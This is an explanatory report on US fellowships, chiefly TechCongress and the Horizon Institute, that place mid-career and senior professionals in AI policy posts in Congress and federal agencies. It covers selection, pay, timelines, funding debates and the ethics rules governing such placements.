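# Fellowships that place mid-career and senior professionals in US AI policy roles

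## What these fellowships are and where they came from

A placement fellowship selects a person, finds them a full-time post in a government office or think tank, and pays them while the host directs their work. For example, Kent Keil, a Marine Corps veteran with a decade of experience in technology and military operations, is spending 2026 as a fellow in the office of Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, working on AI, data, quantum technology and workforce policy. TechCongress, a nonprofit that has placed technologists in Congress since 2016, pays his stipend.

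Seven of the 15 members of Keil's class are senior fellows, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. Evan Straka works for Senator Mark Warner of Virginia on AI and the future of work. He has ten years of experience in private finance, nonprofits and federal agencies, according to TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. Daniel Reichert, formerly a cryptography architect at LinkedIn, handles privacy and cybersecurity for Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon.

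Fellows do much the same work as other congressional aides. According to a TechCongress job posting (2026), they research policy, explain technical issues to members and staff, write legislation, prepare hearings and investigations, and build coalitions. A fellow reports to a senior staffer in the office, such as the legislative director. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that runs the other main program, divides the roles the same way. Horizon provides the salary and benefits, and the host organization fully supervises and directs the work, according to the call for applicants in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Most of the arguments about these programs stem from this split between the organization that pays fellows and the office that directs their work.

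### Other things that go by the name of fellowship

In Washington, the word "fellowship" covers several quite different arrangements. Some fellowships train people who already have government jobs, which gives their offices more knowledge but no additional staff. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center technology policy nonprofit, runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship of this type for mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes the fellowship and the foundation's network for more senior policymakers, which offers dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Georgetown University's McCourt School also trains sitting congressional staffers through its *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship*.

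Other fellowships pay for research or policy writing. GovAI, which studies how to govern AI, brings fellows to Washington for three months to research a topic of their choice under a supervisor. They may produce a report, a journal article or an op-ed, according to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*. The Federation of American Scientists chose its 2026 AI safety fellows from 3,700 applicants and asks them to develop detailed policy proposals, according to its *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). These fellows address the government from outside, while a placement fellow in a Senate office drafts memos for the senator.

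The most similar programs are ones the government runs and pays for itself. Under the Presidential Innovation Fellows program, federal agencies apply to host technologists for a term. In late 2023 the program invited agencies to submit AI projects for a dedicated cohort in summer 2024, according to Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Work with us*. The Trump administration's Tech Force assigns young technology employees to agencies for two-year tours, and a House bill would give them a faster route to permanent jobs, as Newhouse (2026) reports in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*. Like placement fellowships, these programs have short terms and so raise some of the same worries about turnover, but they don't raise the question of what a private funder gets for its money.

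The title "fellow" alone therefore doesn't show what kind of position someone holds. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced in October 2026 that he was hiring an "AI fellow", but for his own personal staff. Some placement fellows never enter government, because Horizon also places people in think tanks, the only posts open to its junior fellows.

### Who handles AI in a congressional office, a committee and an agency

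Each of the 535 voting members of Congress has a personal office, with staff who work for that member alone. They advise on votes, draft bills and deal with constituents. Because the offices are small, an aide can quickly become closely involved in the member's decisions. In New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* (2021), TechCongress founder Travis Moore compared Congress to "535 small businesses" and told prospective fellows they would have direct access to the member.

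Because personal offices are small, their staff also don't specialize much. Moran told Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...*, that every other office has a designated person for AI questions who also has to handle several other subjects. Irwin found that apparently no House member directly employed anyone to work only on AI. A fellow who spends most of the week on AI may therefore be the closest thing a personal office has to an AI specialist.

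Committees have more of the technical knowledge. Each covers a field, such as commerce or the judiciary, and can hold hearings and investigate. Most can also amend bills, in sessions called markups, before the full chamber votes. Committee staff brief the committee's members, and each member's personal staff then interpret the material and fit it to the member's priorities. The two parties hire separately, so fellows' postings read "majority staff" or "minority staff". The majority hires more people, so when control of the House changes, as it is set to do in January 2027, the incoming party chooses most of the few AI experts there.

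The core of this workforce dates from 1946, when Congress authorized its standing committees to hire professional staff (subject experts rather than clerks) so that it could oversee an executive branch that the New Deal and the Second World War had greatly enlarged. As an example of what such staff can do, Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, cites a House antitrust subcommittee's investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook. Over 16 months in 2019 and 2020, the subcommittee collected almost 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people. Lenhart, who was a technologist and aide in Congress at the time, also reports that House committee staff fell from 2,233 in 1992 to 1,947 in 1994, and then to 1,258 in 1995, after a new Republican majority had carried out its promise to cut committee staff by a third. In 2023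 there were 1,170.

The kind of office a fellow joins affects how directly they can work on legislation. Hope Mango, a former Army officer and weapons analyst in Keil's class, works on AI and semiconductors for the House select committee on competition with China. That committee has a team of technology staff, but it cannot mark up bills or send them to the floor. A fellow on the Senate Commerce Committee can work on the text of a bill as it advances.

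Executive agencies carry out the laws that Congress passes. They write and enforce regulations, award grants and contracts, and buy technology for their own use. They are far larger than any congressional office, and political appointees lead them while career civil servants do most of the work. Responsibility for AI is divided among them by function. Within the Department of Commerce, for instance, one bureau administers export controls on advanced chips, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology works on how to measure and test AI systems. Horizon has placed fellows at Commerce, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Agency posts can take longer to enter than congressional ones because several of the offices that might host a fellow require a security clearance.

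### From science fellows to AI fellows

Policy fellowships for scientists are much older than the current interest in AI. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has funded scientists to work on policy in Congress and federal agencies since the early 1970s, and in 2023 it placed more than 270 of them. Other scientific societies also sponsor their own fellows. Optica's *Congressional Fellowships* describes how the optics society's fellows attend an intensive AAAS orientation in September and then interview with congressional offices until they secure a post. These programs were never meant for beginners; the American Physical Society, for example, requires a doctorate in physics or a related field, or a master's degree and three years of work, according to Illinois Physics' *Now Open*.

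TechCongress grew out of Moore's frustration as legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, in the early 2010s. Moore had to work out Waxman's position on the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, a bill about how companies and the government share information on cyber threats, but could find nobody in Congress to answer his technical questions. "I went to a big tech company. And that made me deeply uncomfortable," he told Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) traces his model to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows, who bring medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year.

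Travis Moore founded TechCongress in 2015, and it started work the next year with two fellows. Until 2021 it operated from the Open Technology Institute at New America, a Washington think tank, according to New America's profile *Travis Moore*. By February 2026 it had placed 140 people.

TechCongress began with a fellowship for experienced professionals and added a junior track later. Moore wanted "someone who has spent a lot of time in tech sector", as he said in IAPP's *TechCongress fellowship aims to translate language between tech legislative communities*. The original fellowship came to require at least six years of professional experience, and some fellows have had more than twenty. In May 2018, TechCongress' *Announcing the Inaugural Congressional Innovation Scholar* introduced Katherine Pratt as the first in a program for graduate and postdoctoral students. The following year, NYU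 ITP (2019) carried a recruiting notice for two to four more scholars, open only to current students and recent graduates with a technical background.

The names have since changed, which can mislead anyone comparing classes. In 2021 a "Congressional Innovation Fellow" was a mid-career recruit, but in 2026 that title belongs to the early-career program, which is for people with two to six years of experience. The mid-career program has become the "Senior" fellowship, which requires at least eight years of work or postgraduate study.

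Horizon began with a hiring problem at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, was on the team that launched the center, where he studied the AI workforce and helped recruit staff. Around 2019 he kept meeting applicants who knew the technology well but had no experience in policy. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to teach policy people the basics of AI. He tried to point the technical applicants elsewhere, but he recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that there were very few programs to send them to.

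Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, agreed to try the idea. It was the main funder of the Georgetown center and already knew Zwetsloot through that work. Because he had no nonprofit and had never run one, Open Philanthropy housed the project as its technology policy fellowship and put almost $3 million into the 2022 class. Zwetsloot says he ran it independently. One cycle persuaded him that there were enough willing hosts and enough good candidates. He then launched a separate organization, Horizon, which he says had always been the plan. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon start-up grants, but it needed to find other donors too. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

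The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the rush of AI bills that followed led AAAS, which runs the oldest program, to place AI fellows too. At a dinner in July 2023, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, suggested to the head of AAAS that it set up a special group of them. He argued that Congress would otherwise have no specialists to advise it until the next regular class started in September 2024. AAAS had six fellows in place by October, with AI companies paying part of the cost. Five had doctorates and two had worked for big technology firms. They went to the Senate Banking Committee and to the offices of Rounds, Wyden, Martin Heinrich, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly. Rounds and Heinrich already had fellows funded by Open Philanthropy. With Keil's arrival, Rounds's office has now had fellows through AAAS, Open Philanthropy and TechCongress.

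Horizon is the program that expanded from less senior roles to more senior ones. An earlier call for applicants, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, offered entry-level and mid-career roles. For its 2027 class, advertised in summer 2026, Horizon added a senior level, typically for people with at least twelve years of full-time work and extensive leadership experience. It expects these fellows to lead projects and advise senior decision-makers.

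In the same summer, Horizon recruited for a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship, with year-long posts in the executive branch only. The regular fellowship helps people move into public service, while this one looks for people who can contribute "from day one" and encourages former government employees to apply. The call in Ogar (2026), *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, says the need is urgent because the latest AI models had made the security risks plain and agencies were short of staff who understood them. One of the fellowship's two tracks accepts people with as little as two years of experience, so only the senior track, typically for those with ten to fifteen or more years, is clearly for experienced professionals.

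Supporters of these fellowships say experienced outsiders give policymakers knowledge they would otherwise have to get from the companies they oversee, and Moore says this makes the fellows "firmer checks on special interests". Critics of the programs' philanthropic funders, especially Open Philanthropy, say the funders steer attention toward AI's long-term risks and away from the harm it does now. Watchdogs such as Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight see a conflict of interest whenever an industry helps pay the staff who work on regulating it. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, worries more about turnover than funding, because people who leave after a year or two cannot give Congress the lasting expertise that permanent staff would.

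## How experienced candidates are recruited, matched and paid

Horizon and TechCongress choose their fellows before matching them with offices, so a senator who wants help with AI can interview only people a program has already selected. Fellows decide which offices to approach and can turn down offers.

### Horizon's regular cycle

The Horizon Fellowship takes close to a year from the application deadline to the first day of work. Some fellows first meet Horizon at an AI policy workshop it runs in Washington with the Foundation for American Innovation. Participants talk to hiring managers, hear about open jobs and meet others changing careers. The first application form takes about 15 minutes. Many past participants later joined the Horizon Fellowship or one of the two organizations' other programs, according to a notice on Harvard's careers site (2026).

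Applications for Horizon's 2027 class closed on August 30, 2026. Applicants chose one of three tracks (the executive branch, Congress or think tanks) and answered written questions. The remaining steps are interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Candidates need to know their technology well, whether from a job, research or their own reading, but they don't need policy experience. In the call for applications that Binghamton University reposted, Horizon says it values ability and attitude above formal credentials, and that its fellows have included historians, doctors and engineers.

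Training runs from January to March 2027. It lasts ten weeks, according to the notice at Rutgers, and is remote and part-time, so fellows can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practice writing memos and analyzing policy. At the end they spend a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work on emerging technology.

Fellows look for a host in April and May. This is much like an ordinary job search, except that Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and prepares fellows for interviews. Horizon says most fellows get more than one offer and nearly all find a post. It presumably helps that hosts don't have to pay the fellows' salaries. Fellow and host then agree on a start date, usually in the summer and no later than August, and Horizon starts paying the salary when the placement begins.

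For 2027 Horizon has three levels:

| Level | Typical experience | First term | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Less than 3 years of full-time work, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 |
| Fellow | 3 or more years of relevant full-time work, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | 12 or more years of full-time work, with extensive leadership experience | 12 months | $190,000 and up |

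Everyone also receives $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and, if they have to move to Washington, up to $3,000 for relocation. Fellows and senior fellows may be able to renew for a second term. The middle level can include both someone who has just finished a doctorate and an engineer with eleven years in industry, each on a base salary of $130,000.

### The AI Rapid Response Fellowship

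Horizon's other fellowship, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, skips most of this timetable. Applications were due on July 22, 2026, less than three weeks after Ogar posted the call. Horizon planned to assess candidates over the following weeks through interviews, a work test and reference checks, and to start placing them as soon as possible. The call doesn't mention a training course like the ten-week one that regular fellows take. Horizon can do without one because it expects these fellows to be useful from the first day.

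Horizon announced the program in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a newsletter issue about an executive order and a national security memorandum on AI security. Horizon promised to move experienced people into federal offices "on an accelerated timeline". A candidate who applied to the regular program that summer would not have reached an agency until mid-2027.

For this fellowship, Horizon wanted people who had built or tested AI systems, as well as specialists in cybersecurity, biosecurity, intelligence analysis, supply chains and Chinese policy. Some fellows would be deeply technical and others would know more about policy. All had to be US citizens, whereas fellows in the regular program need only be eligible to work in the United States. Horizon didn't name the executive branch offices that would host the fellows. Nearly all the posts would be in Washington, but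 a few would be remote or in other cities where the host agency has an office, such as San Francisco.

Pay is much higher than in the regular program. Established professionals, typically with two to six or more years of experience, get $170,000 to $200,000 or more. Senior fellows get $250,000 or more, depending on how senior the post is. Both groups also receive a stipend for benefits, and fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) also lists money for relocation and professional development. Someone with four years of experience would therefore earn at least $40,000 more than in the regular fellowship, and a senior fellow's starting salary is $60,000 higher. Horizon doesn't explain the difference in its call. The most likely reason is that it wanted people who could be useful immediately, and such people tend to have well-paid jobs already.

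As of early December 2026, Horizon did not appear to have announced who received these fellowships or where they were working, so it is too early to judge whether a nonprofit can place people in agencies much faster than its usual cycle allows.

Two years earlier, TechCongress recruited mid- to late-career technologists for a similar program, a one-year fellowship helping federal agencies with the many tasks set by President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It asked for at least seven years of work or postgraduate study in a relevant field. Fellows could be placed in agencies including the departments of State, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, according to TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship*, and would start in August or September 2024 if they had passed a federal background check by then. WISP's *The AI Safety Fellowship*, a notice for what appears to be the same program, describes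 it as a one-time effort and lists a stipend of $190,000. That stipend is nearly double what TechCongress now pays its senior fellows in Congress.

### TechCongress's senior program

TechCongress requires senior fellows to have eight years of experience, a lower threshold than Horizon's. Graduate school and full-time military service count toward the eight years, so a computer scientist with a five-year doctorate and three years at a company qualifies. Applicants with seven years fall into an intermediate tier, with a stipend between the two standard ones. Fellows must be US citizens, with an exception for people eligible for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a program that defers deportation for some immigrants who came to the country as children.

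TechCongress's job posting lists a senior stipend of $100,600 for 2027. *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, also from TechCongress, lists $96,750 for 2026. TechCongress and Horizon offer the same headline figure of $78,000 at the junior level, but even Horizon's middle level pays almost $30,000 more than TechCongress's senior level.

Applications for TechCongress' 2027 class closed on June 25, 2026. Candidates submitted an essay on their qualifications, another on their motivations, a technology policy memo, and a résumé without their name or photograph. A technical panel scores the applications without knowing who wrote them, and looks especially for people who can explain technology to others. The best candidates have a 20-minute interview and then a 45-minute one. TechCongress checks references before making offers, and it aimed to settle the class by mid-November, according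 to its *Selection Timeline*.

For its June 2023 class, TechCongress invited 15 to 20 people to the second interview and asked them all the same questions. Interviewers had to submit their ratings before discussing a candidate, according to TechCongress' *The Selections Process for our June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. These are sensible precautions against favoritism. Well-known engineers' names also can't help them in the first round, because candidates can list their publications only with their own names blacked out.

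TechCongress fellows start the program before they know which office they will join. They arrive in early January and spend three weeks in orientation, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. They learn about floor procedure, committees, memos and oversight letters, and visit universities, civil society groups and technology companies to hear different views on the main policy debates. They then have three weeks to find an office. TechCongress arranges interviews with offices that have asked for a fellow and uses its contacts to reach others. About six weeks of a senior fellow's year pass before regular office work begins. A Horizon fellow does all of this before leaving their old job. The risk of not being placed seems small in either program, since TechCongress says no fellow has ever failed to find a placement. But a TechCongress fellow has to resign and move without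 knowing whether the post will be on a committee or in a member's personal office.

TechCongress prefers applicants who hope to contribute broadly, and says on its *About Us* page that it avoids those with "more narrow interests, policy objectives, or agendas". By contrast, Open Philanthropy's technology policy fellowship, from which Horizon grew, was especially interested in applicants who shared the funder's focus, according to the announcement *Technology Policy Fellowship*.

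TechCongress prefers generalists, but for 2027 it hoped to find one or two fellows with a background in climate and energy, government innovation, or science and research. It wants to avoid people who come to Congress to get a particular bill passed. Expertise is harder to distinguish from an agenda in experienced people than in beginners, because someone who has spent fifteen years in computer security will usually have firm opinions about encryption. TechCongress doesn't say how its interviewers tell the difference.

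Aleena Khan, who manages TechCongress's programs and outreach, writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (2026) that many good candidates assume they can't apply because they have never worked in government. TechCongress now talks openly about this self-doubt and publicizes the backgrounds of past fellows so that applicants can see people like themselves. It also presents the fellowship year as "essentially, a master's in Congress".

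Khan also found that TechCongress had to broaden its definition of a technologist. In its first years, it looked for people with degrees or experience in science and engineering. As technology became an issue in housing and health care, it began to take journalists, geneticists, public health researchers and economists, and offices were eager to have them. TechCongress also learned to tell applicants more. It now gives candidates a guide before each interview and tells them how many people it is interviewing, and it has promised updates every 30 days.

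Khan's last lesson concerns applications written with AI, which TechCongress chose not to ban because it decided a ban wouldn't work. It accepts that language models can help with brainstorming and editing, especially for the policy memo, but Khan says reviewers notice when applicants use them to answer personal questions. Selection is now harder because the first round depends entirely on anonymous written work, and a model can write a competent policy memo for anyone, so the interviews probably count for more than they used to.

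TechCongress may also have had trouble filling its 2026 class. It was aiming for 20 fellows (TechCongress, 2025) and placed 15. It also reopened applications for a limited period, took them on a rolling basis and, according to *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*, did not advertise the extra round widely. A shortage of suitable applicants would explain this, but so would late withdrawals or a smaller budget, and TechCongress hasn't given a reason.

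### Horizon's Career Accelerator

Horizon runs a nine-month Career Accelerator for experienced people who want to move into AI policy but aren't ready to commit to a full-time placement or can't wait for one. It also takes students and recent graduates. The current round runs from September 2026 to May 2027. Participants get a mentor, career advice, introductions to hiring managers and help with applications. The program usually takes less than two hours a week, so participants can easily combine it with a job. An optional virtual course takes up to five hours a week for four to six weeks.

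The most unusual feature is that participants can ask for up to $100,000 each to cover unpaid or badly paid policy work, courses and conferences, or a move to Washington for a specific opportunity. They write a proposal of about 1,000 words, and Horizon decides based on how much it thinks the money would help their policy career. They don't need an offer in hand. Horizon hoped to attract, among others, mid-career professionals who need to bridge a transition of three to twelve months, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026).

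Accelerator participants have to find their own positions, so the program is not a placement fellowship, and Horizon directs anyone who mainly wants a one- or two-year post to its regular program. The $100,000 is a maximum that Horizon doesn't guarantee. But the accelerator has no minimum experience requirement and no fixed list of hosts, so it can help people whose plans don't suit a fellowship. Horizon's examples include a professor who wants to do policy projects alongside research.

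### What a security manager would earn

Consider a security manager at a technology company who has fifteen years of experience, is a US citizen and lives outside Washington. In the summer of 2026 the manager could have applied to all four programs, on these terms:

| Program | Apply by | Dates | Base pay for a year | Other money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship, senior level | August 30 | Summer 2027 to summer 2028 | $190,000 and up | Up to $23,000 |
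| AI Rapid Response Fellowship, senior track | July 22 | One year, starting as soon as possible | $250,000 and up | Benefits stipend, relocation and professional development |
| TechCongress, senior program | June 25 | January to December 2027 | $100,600 | Up to $13,600 |
| Career Accelerator | June 21 | September 2026 to May 2027 | None | Grants of up to $100,000 |

The total for a year is about $213,000 in Horizon's regular program and $114,200 in TechCongress's. The TechCongress figure assumes that the manager claims every allowance: $425 a month toward health insurance, $2,000 each for moving, first-month accommodation, travel and professional development, and $500 for clothes. TechCongress fellows can also extend by a month to write about their experience and look for a job, which would add about $8,400 in stipend. Both programs place people in Congress, so one security manager in a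 Senate office could receive almost $100,000 more than another with an identical career.

The manager might not get the highest pay in the table. Horizon expected to consider most Rapid Response applicants for its less senior track, where pay starts at $170,000. Fifteen years of experience is typical of the senior track, but a host office also needs a senior role for the person to fill.

Start dates also affect the manager's finances. In Horizon's regular program, the manager can keep a company salary during training and matching, probably until the summer of 2027. TechCongress would need the manager in Washington in the first days of January.

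For fellows in agencies, the natural pay comparison is the General Schedule, the scale for most white-collar civil servants. The government's Presidential Innovation Fellows program has hired technologists in their first year at the lowest step of the top grade, GS-15. In Washington that step pays about $169,000 in 2026, and the whole scale is capped at $197,200. Horizon's senior base salary starts just below that cap. The Rapid Response senior salary starts more than $50,000 above it, so a fellow could easily earn more than the career official who supervises them.

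The contrast is sharper in Congress, where members have earned $174,000 since 2009. A senior Horizon fellow would earn at least $16,000 more than the senator or representative they advise, while a TechCongress senior fellow would earn less than three-fifths of the member's salary. The House has allowed its best-paid aides to earn more than members since 2021, when it set the staff maximum at $199,300, and it has since raised that limit. A House aide can therefore earn $190,000, but salaries that high normally go to an office's most senior staff. TechCongress's stipend fits more easily into an ordinary office's pay structure, but it is much less likely to draw a security manager away from industry.

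### What puts senior applicants off

No program seems to have published figures on why people decline an offer or never apply. The evidence comes from the programs' rules and from what their staff and supporters report.

Supporters most readily mention lower pay as a deterrent. Founders Pledge, a charity that recommends Horizon to donors, says in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that government pays scientists and technologists much less than private companies do, and that government hiring is slow and hard to navigate. A fellowship solves the hiring problem better than the pay problem. Horizon's top salaries suggest that it takes the pay gap seriously, and TechCongress made a similar choice about pay in 2024 when it needed experienced people for agencies. Some technologists still accept lower pay. Daniel Reichert, the former LinkedIn cryptography architect, joined the 2026 class at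 TechCongress, where the senior stipend was under $100,000.

Relocation is harder to avoid. TechCongress doesn't allow remote work, because fellows accompany members to hearings and floor votes. Its allowances for moving and the first month's accommodation total at most $4,000. Regular Horizon fellows must live in the Washington area throughout their placement. A person with a family and a house elsewhere has to move for a job that may last only twelve months. The exceptions are the few Rapid Response posts in other cities and TechCongress's 2024 agency program, which also offered San Francisco as a possible base.

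Lacking a security clearance is more likely to limit where a fellow can work than to keep them out of a fellowship. TechCongress doesn't require one, but warns that committees whose work involves classified material may be reluctant to take fellows. For Rapid Response posts, Horizon prefers candidates who hold or have held a clearance because it can place them much faster. It still encourages others to apply and expects some placements to need no clearance. Mid-career technologists from private companies are less likely to have a clearance than equally experienced former officials, so they may find the offices with the most sensitive work the hardest to enter.

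Company shares are a particular problem for senior people, who have had more time to accumulate them. TechCongress requires fellows to sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest that would disqualify them from a congressional fellowship. The rule covers significant financial interests, including those of a partner or dependents, and fellows may also have to file a financial disclosure with the government. TechCongress doesn't say how large a holding would disqualify someone or whether fellows must sell. A security manager with much of their savings in their employer's stock would need to know this before resigning. There is no public count of people who gave up a fellowship because of their shares.

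Self-doubt is better documented than any of these, because people who run the programs have seen it in applicants. Khan describes it as a recurring obstacle over several rounds of recruitment, and Horizon warns in its 2027 call that strong candidates often rule themselves out too early. It is also the cheapest obstacle to remove, because a program can publish accounts of past fellows' careers or hold an information session for very little. Matching a technology company's salary costs a funder hundreds of thousands of dollars per person.

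## The rules that let outside groups pay people who work in government

A federal criminal law (18 U.S.C. 209) bars executive branch employees from taking outside pay for their government duties, and both chambers of Congress bar members from using private money to run their offices. Placement fellowships depend on exceptions to these bans. Agencies can borrow staff from certain outside organizations under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, and congressional offices can accept fellows whose placements are mainly educational.

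### Borrowing staff for a federal agency

The Act's provisions are in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (2018) under the heading "Assignments to and from States", but they also let agencies borrow people from universities, federally funded research centers and some nonprofits. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Companies don't qualify, so an engineer at an AI developer can't use the Act to join an agency while staying on the company's payroll.

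The agency decides whether a nonprofit meets this test by reviewing its articles of incorporation, bylaws, proof of nonprofit status and any other evidence of its work for governments. Under the regulations in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), a rejected group can ask the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, to reconsider. One agency's approval is permanent and other agencies may rely on it, as OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* explains. A nonprofit that trains people and places them in government has a reasonable claim to qualify. OPM publishes a list of organizations with agreements, but it uses data for 2010, twelve years before Horizon existed.

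The person must also have worked for the lending organization for at least 90 days in a career position. This is awkward for a placement fellowship like Horizon, which starts paying its regular fellows only when their placements begin. A fellow who had just left a company would not seem to meet the requirement. Another eligible employer, such as a university, could lend the fellow instead, or the agency could use a different legal authority.

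An agency can bring the person in by appointment or on detail. An appointee becomes a temporary federal employee, and the agency pays the salary, normally at the lowest step of the grade. A person on detail remains an employee of the lending organization, which usually keeps paying them. The agency may reimburse all, some or none of the cost. OPM advises that whichever side benefits more should pay more, but it allows exceptions. A detail without reimbursement is the closest to a placement fellowship, since the nonprofit pays and the agency directs the work.

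An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it for up to two more. After four continuous years, the person must return to the lending organization for at least 12 months before another assignment. Either organization can end the arrangement early, and it ends automatically if the person leaves the lending organization. While at the agency, the person may lead a project and assign work but may not rate federal employees' performance or discipline them.

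OPM encourages agencies to use the Act more, especially for hard-to-fill posts such as those in information technology. But it also tells them not to offer permanent jobs to the people they borrow, and not to use the program "to facilitate career changes". Horizon runs its fellowship partly to help people move into public service. If an agency borrows a Horizon fellow under the Act, OPM expects the fellow to return to the lender, and the written agreement should guarantee them their old position or a comparable one.

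### Shares and outside pay in an agency

People on detail must follow most of the ethics laws that bind the agency's own staff, even though a nonprofit pays them. The most important for a technologist with company shares is section 208 of the criminal code, which bars employees from taking part in government matters that affect their own financial interests or those of their spouse, minor children or outside employer. The ban covers contracts, investigations and rules aimed at a narrow group such as AI developers. It doesn't normally cover broad policy that affects the whole economy. Regulations exempt small holdings in publicly traded companies, but this exemption doesn't cover shares in private companies.

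Because the nonprofit is the fellow's employer, section 208 also bars the fellow from working on matters that affect the nonprofit's finances, such as a grant it has applied for. The section does not automatically cover matters that affect the finances of the nonprofit's donors. So a fellow whose salary comes indirectly from a technology investor may work on a rule that affects the investor's companies, unless the fellow has their own financial interest or another ethics rule applies.

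The Act provides for the lending organization to keep paying people on detail, even though it expressly applies Section 209 to them, which seems to forbid such pay. The two provisions make sense together if the lender may pay the ordinary salary but nobody else may pay extra for the government work. A former employer could not pay an engineer a bonus for joining an agency, and a nonprofit could not top up the federal salary of someone the agency had appointed. The high salaries that Horizon offers would therefore be a problem for fellows on appointment, whose pay has to come from the government.

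Sections 203 and 205 restrict fellows from representing outsiders, including their sponsor, in dealings with the government. Other laws limit their political activity and forbid them to disclose confidential information.

### The 1970 Act does not cover fellows in congressional offices

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that the 1970 Act lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government." The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later repeated the point about Congress. The Act does allow this at federal agencies but, contrary to both articles, not in the offices of senators and representatives.

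The Act covers assignments to a "Federal agency", which the 2025 printing of the U.S. Code defines to include executive agencies, the courts and a few organizations that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The definition doesn't include the House, the Senate, their committees or members' personal offices. OPM can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office is not much like the organizations listed. The House and Senate also have their own rules for fellows, which suggests that the 1970 Act doesn't govern them. A nonprofit could use the Act to send an economist to the Congressional Budget Office, but it would need to use the Senate's rules to send one to Senator Rounds's office.

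The difference matters because the 90-day condition, the four-year limit and section 208 apply to agency assignments and not to fellows in Congress.

### House rules on fellows

In 1977 a House commission concluded that no private company or other outside party should pay for the House's official business, and the House banned "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that supplements a member's official budget. An ethics committee soon extended the ban to free services, reasoning that donated labor is no different from donated cash. It made an exception for internships and fellowships that mainly educate the participant and don't give special interest groups an undue advantage, according to the House Ethics Committee's *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022).

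The rules define a fellow as someone who takes part in an established mid-career education program while their usual employer keeps paying them. That definition fits a company scientist on a year's leave better than a TechCongress fellow, who has left a job and lives on a stipend. But the House Ethics Committee's *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees* (2022) also allows programs that pay stipends, including, in one example, a program that pays a visiting fellow a stipend and health insurance.

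A sponsor can be a university, another nonprofit or a company. It must not be affiliated with a congressional office and should be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. Members can choose the fellows who work for them, but neither they nor their staff may raise money for a program that places people in their own office. The committee encourages members to ask its advice about a program but doesn't require approval.

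House offices should not give a fellow duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, or anyone else the fellow is affiliated with, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge. In the committee's example, a scientist whose pharmaceutical company keeps paying her can work for the House Science Committee if she stays away from legislation that would directly benefit the company. Likewise, a fellow on leave from an AI developer would have to avoid bills that would directly benefit the developer. The guidance doesn't explain how to treat a nonprofit sponsor whose donors have views on AI policy or investments in AI.

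Enforcement is weak by design. The manual says that paid fellows are to follow the same conduct rules as House employees, but that the House technically can't enforce its rules against people it doesn't employ. It recommends that members get fellows to agree to behave properly. The member remains responsible. In the mid-1990s, for example, the committee found that Representative Newt Gingrich had improperly used a volunteer's services while assembling a staff to become Speaker.

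### Senate rules on fellows

The Senate also bans unofficial office accounts but allows fellowships that are mainly educational. According to guidance from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021), the supervising senator decides whether a program passes this test and must not use it mainly to get the office's work done. This standard is strange for a specialist with fifteen years of experience, whom an office wants because of what they already know. TechCongress describes its year-long fellowship as a master's degree in Congress, which fits the rule well. Horizon's Rapid Response Fellowship is for people who can contribute from the first day, and it places them only in the executive branch, which has no such test.

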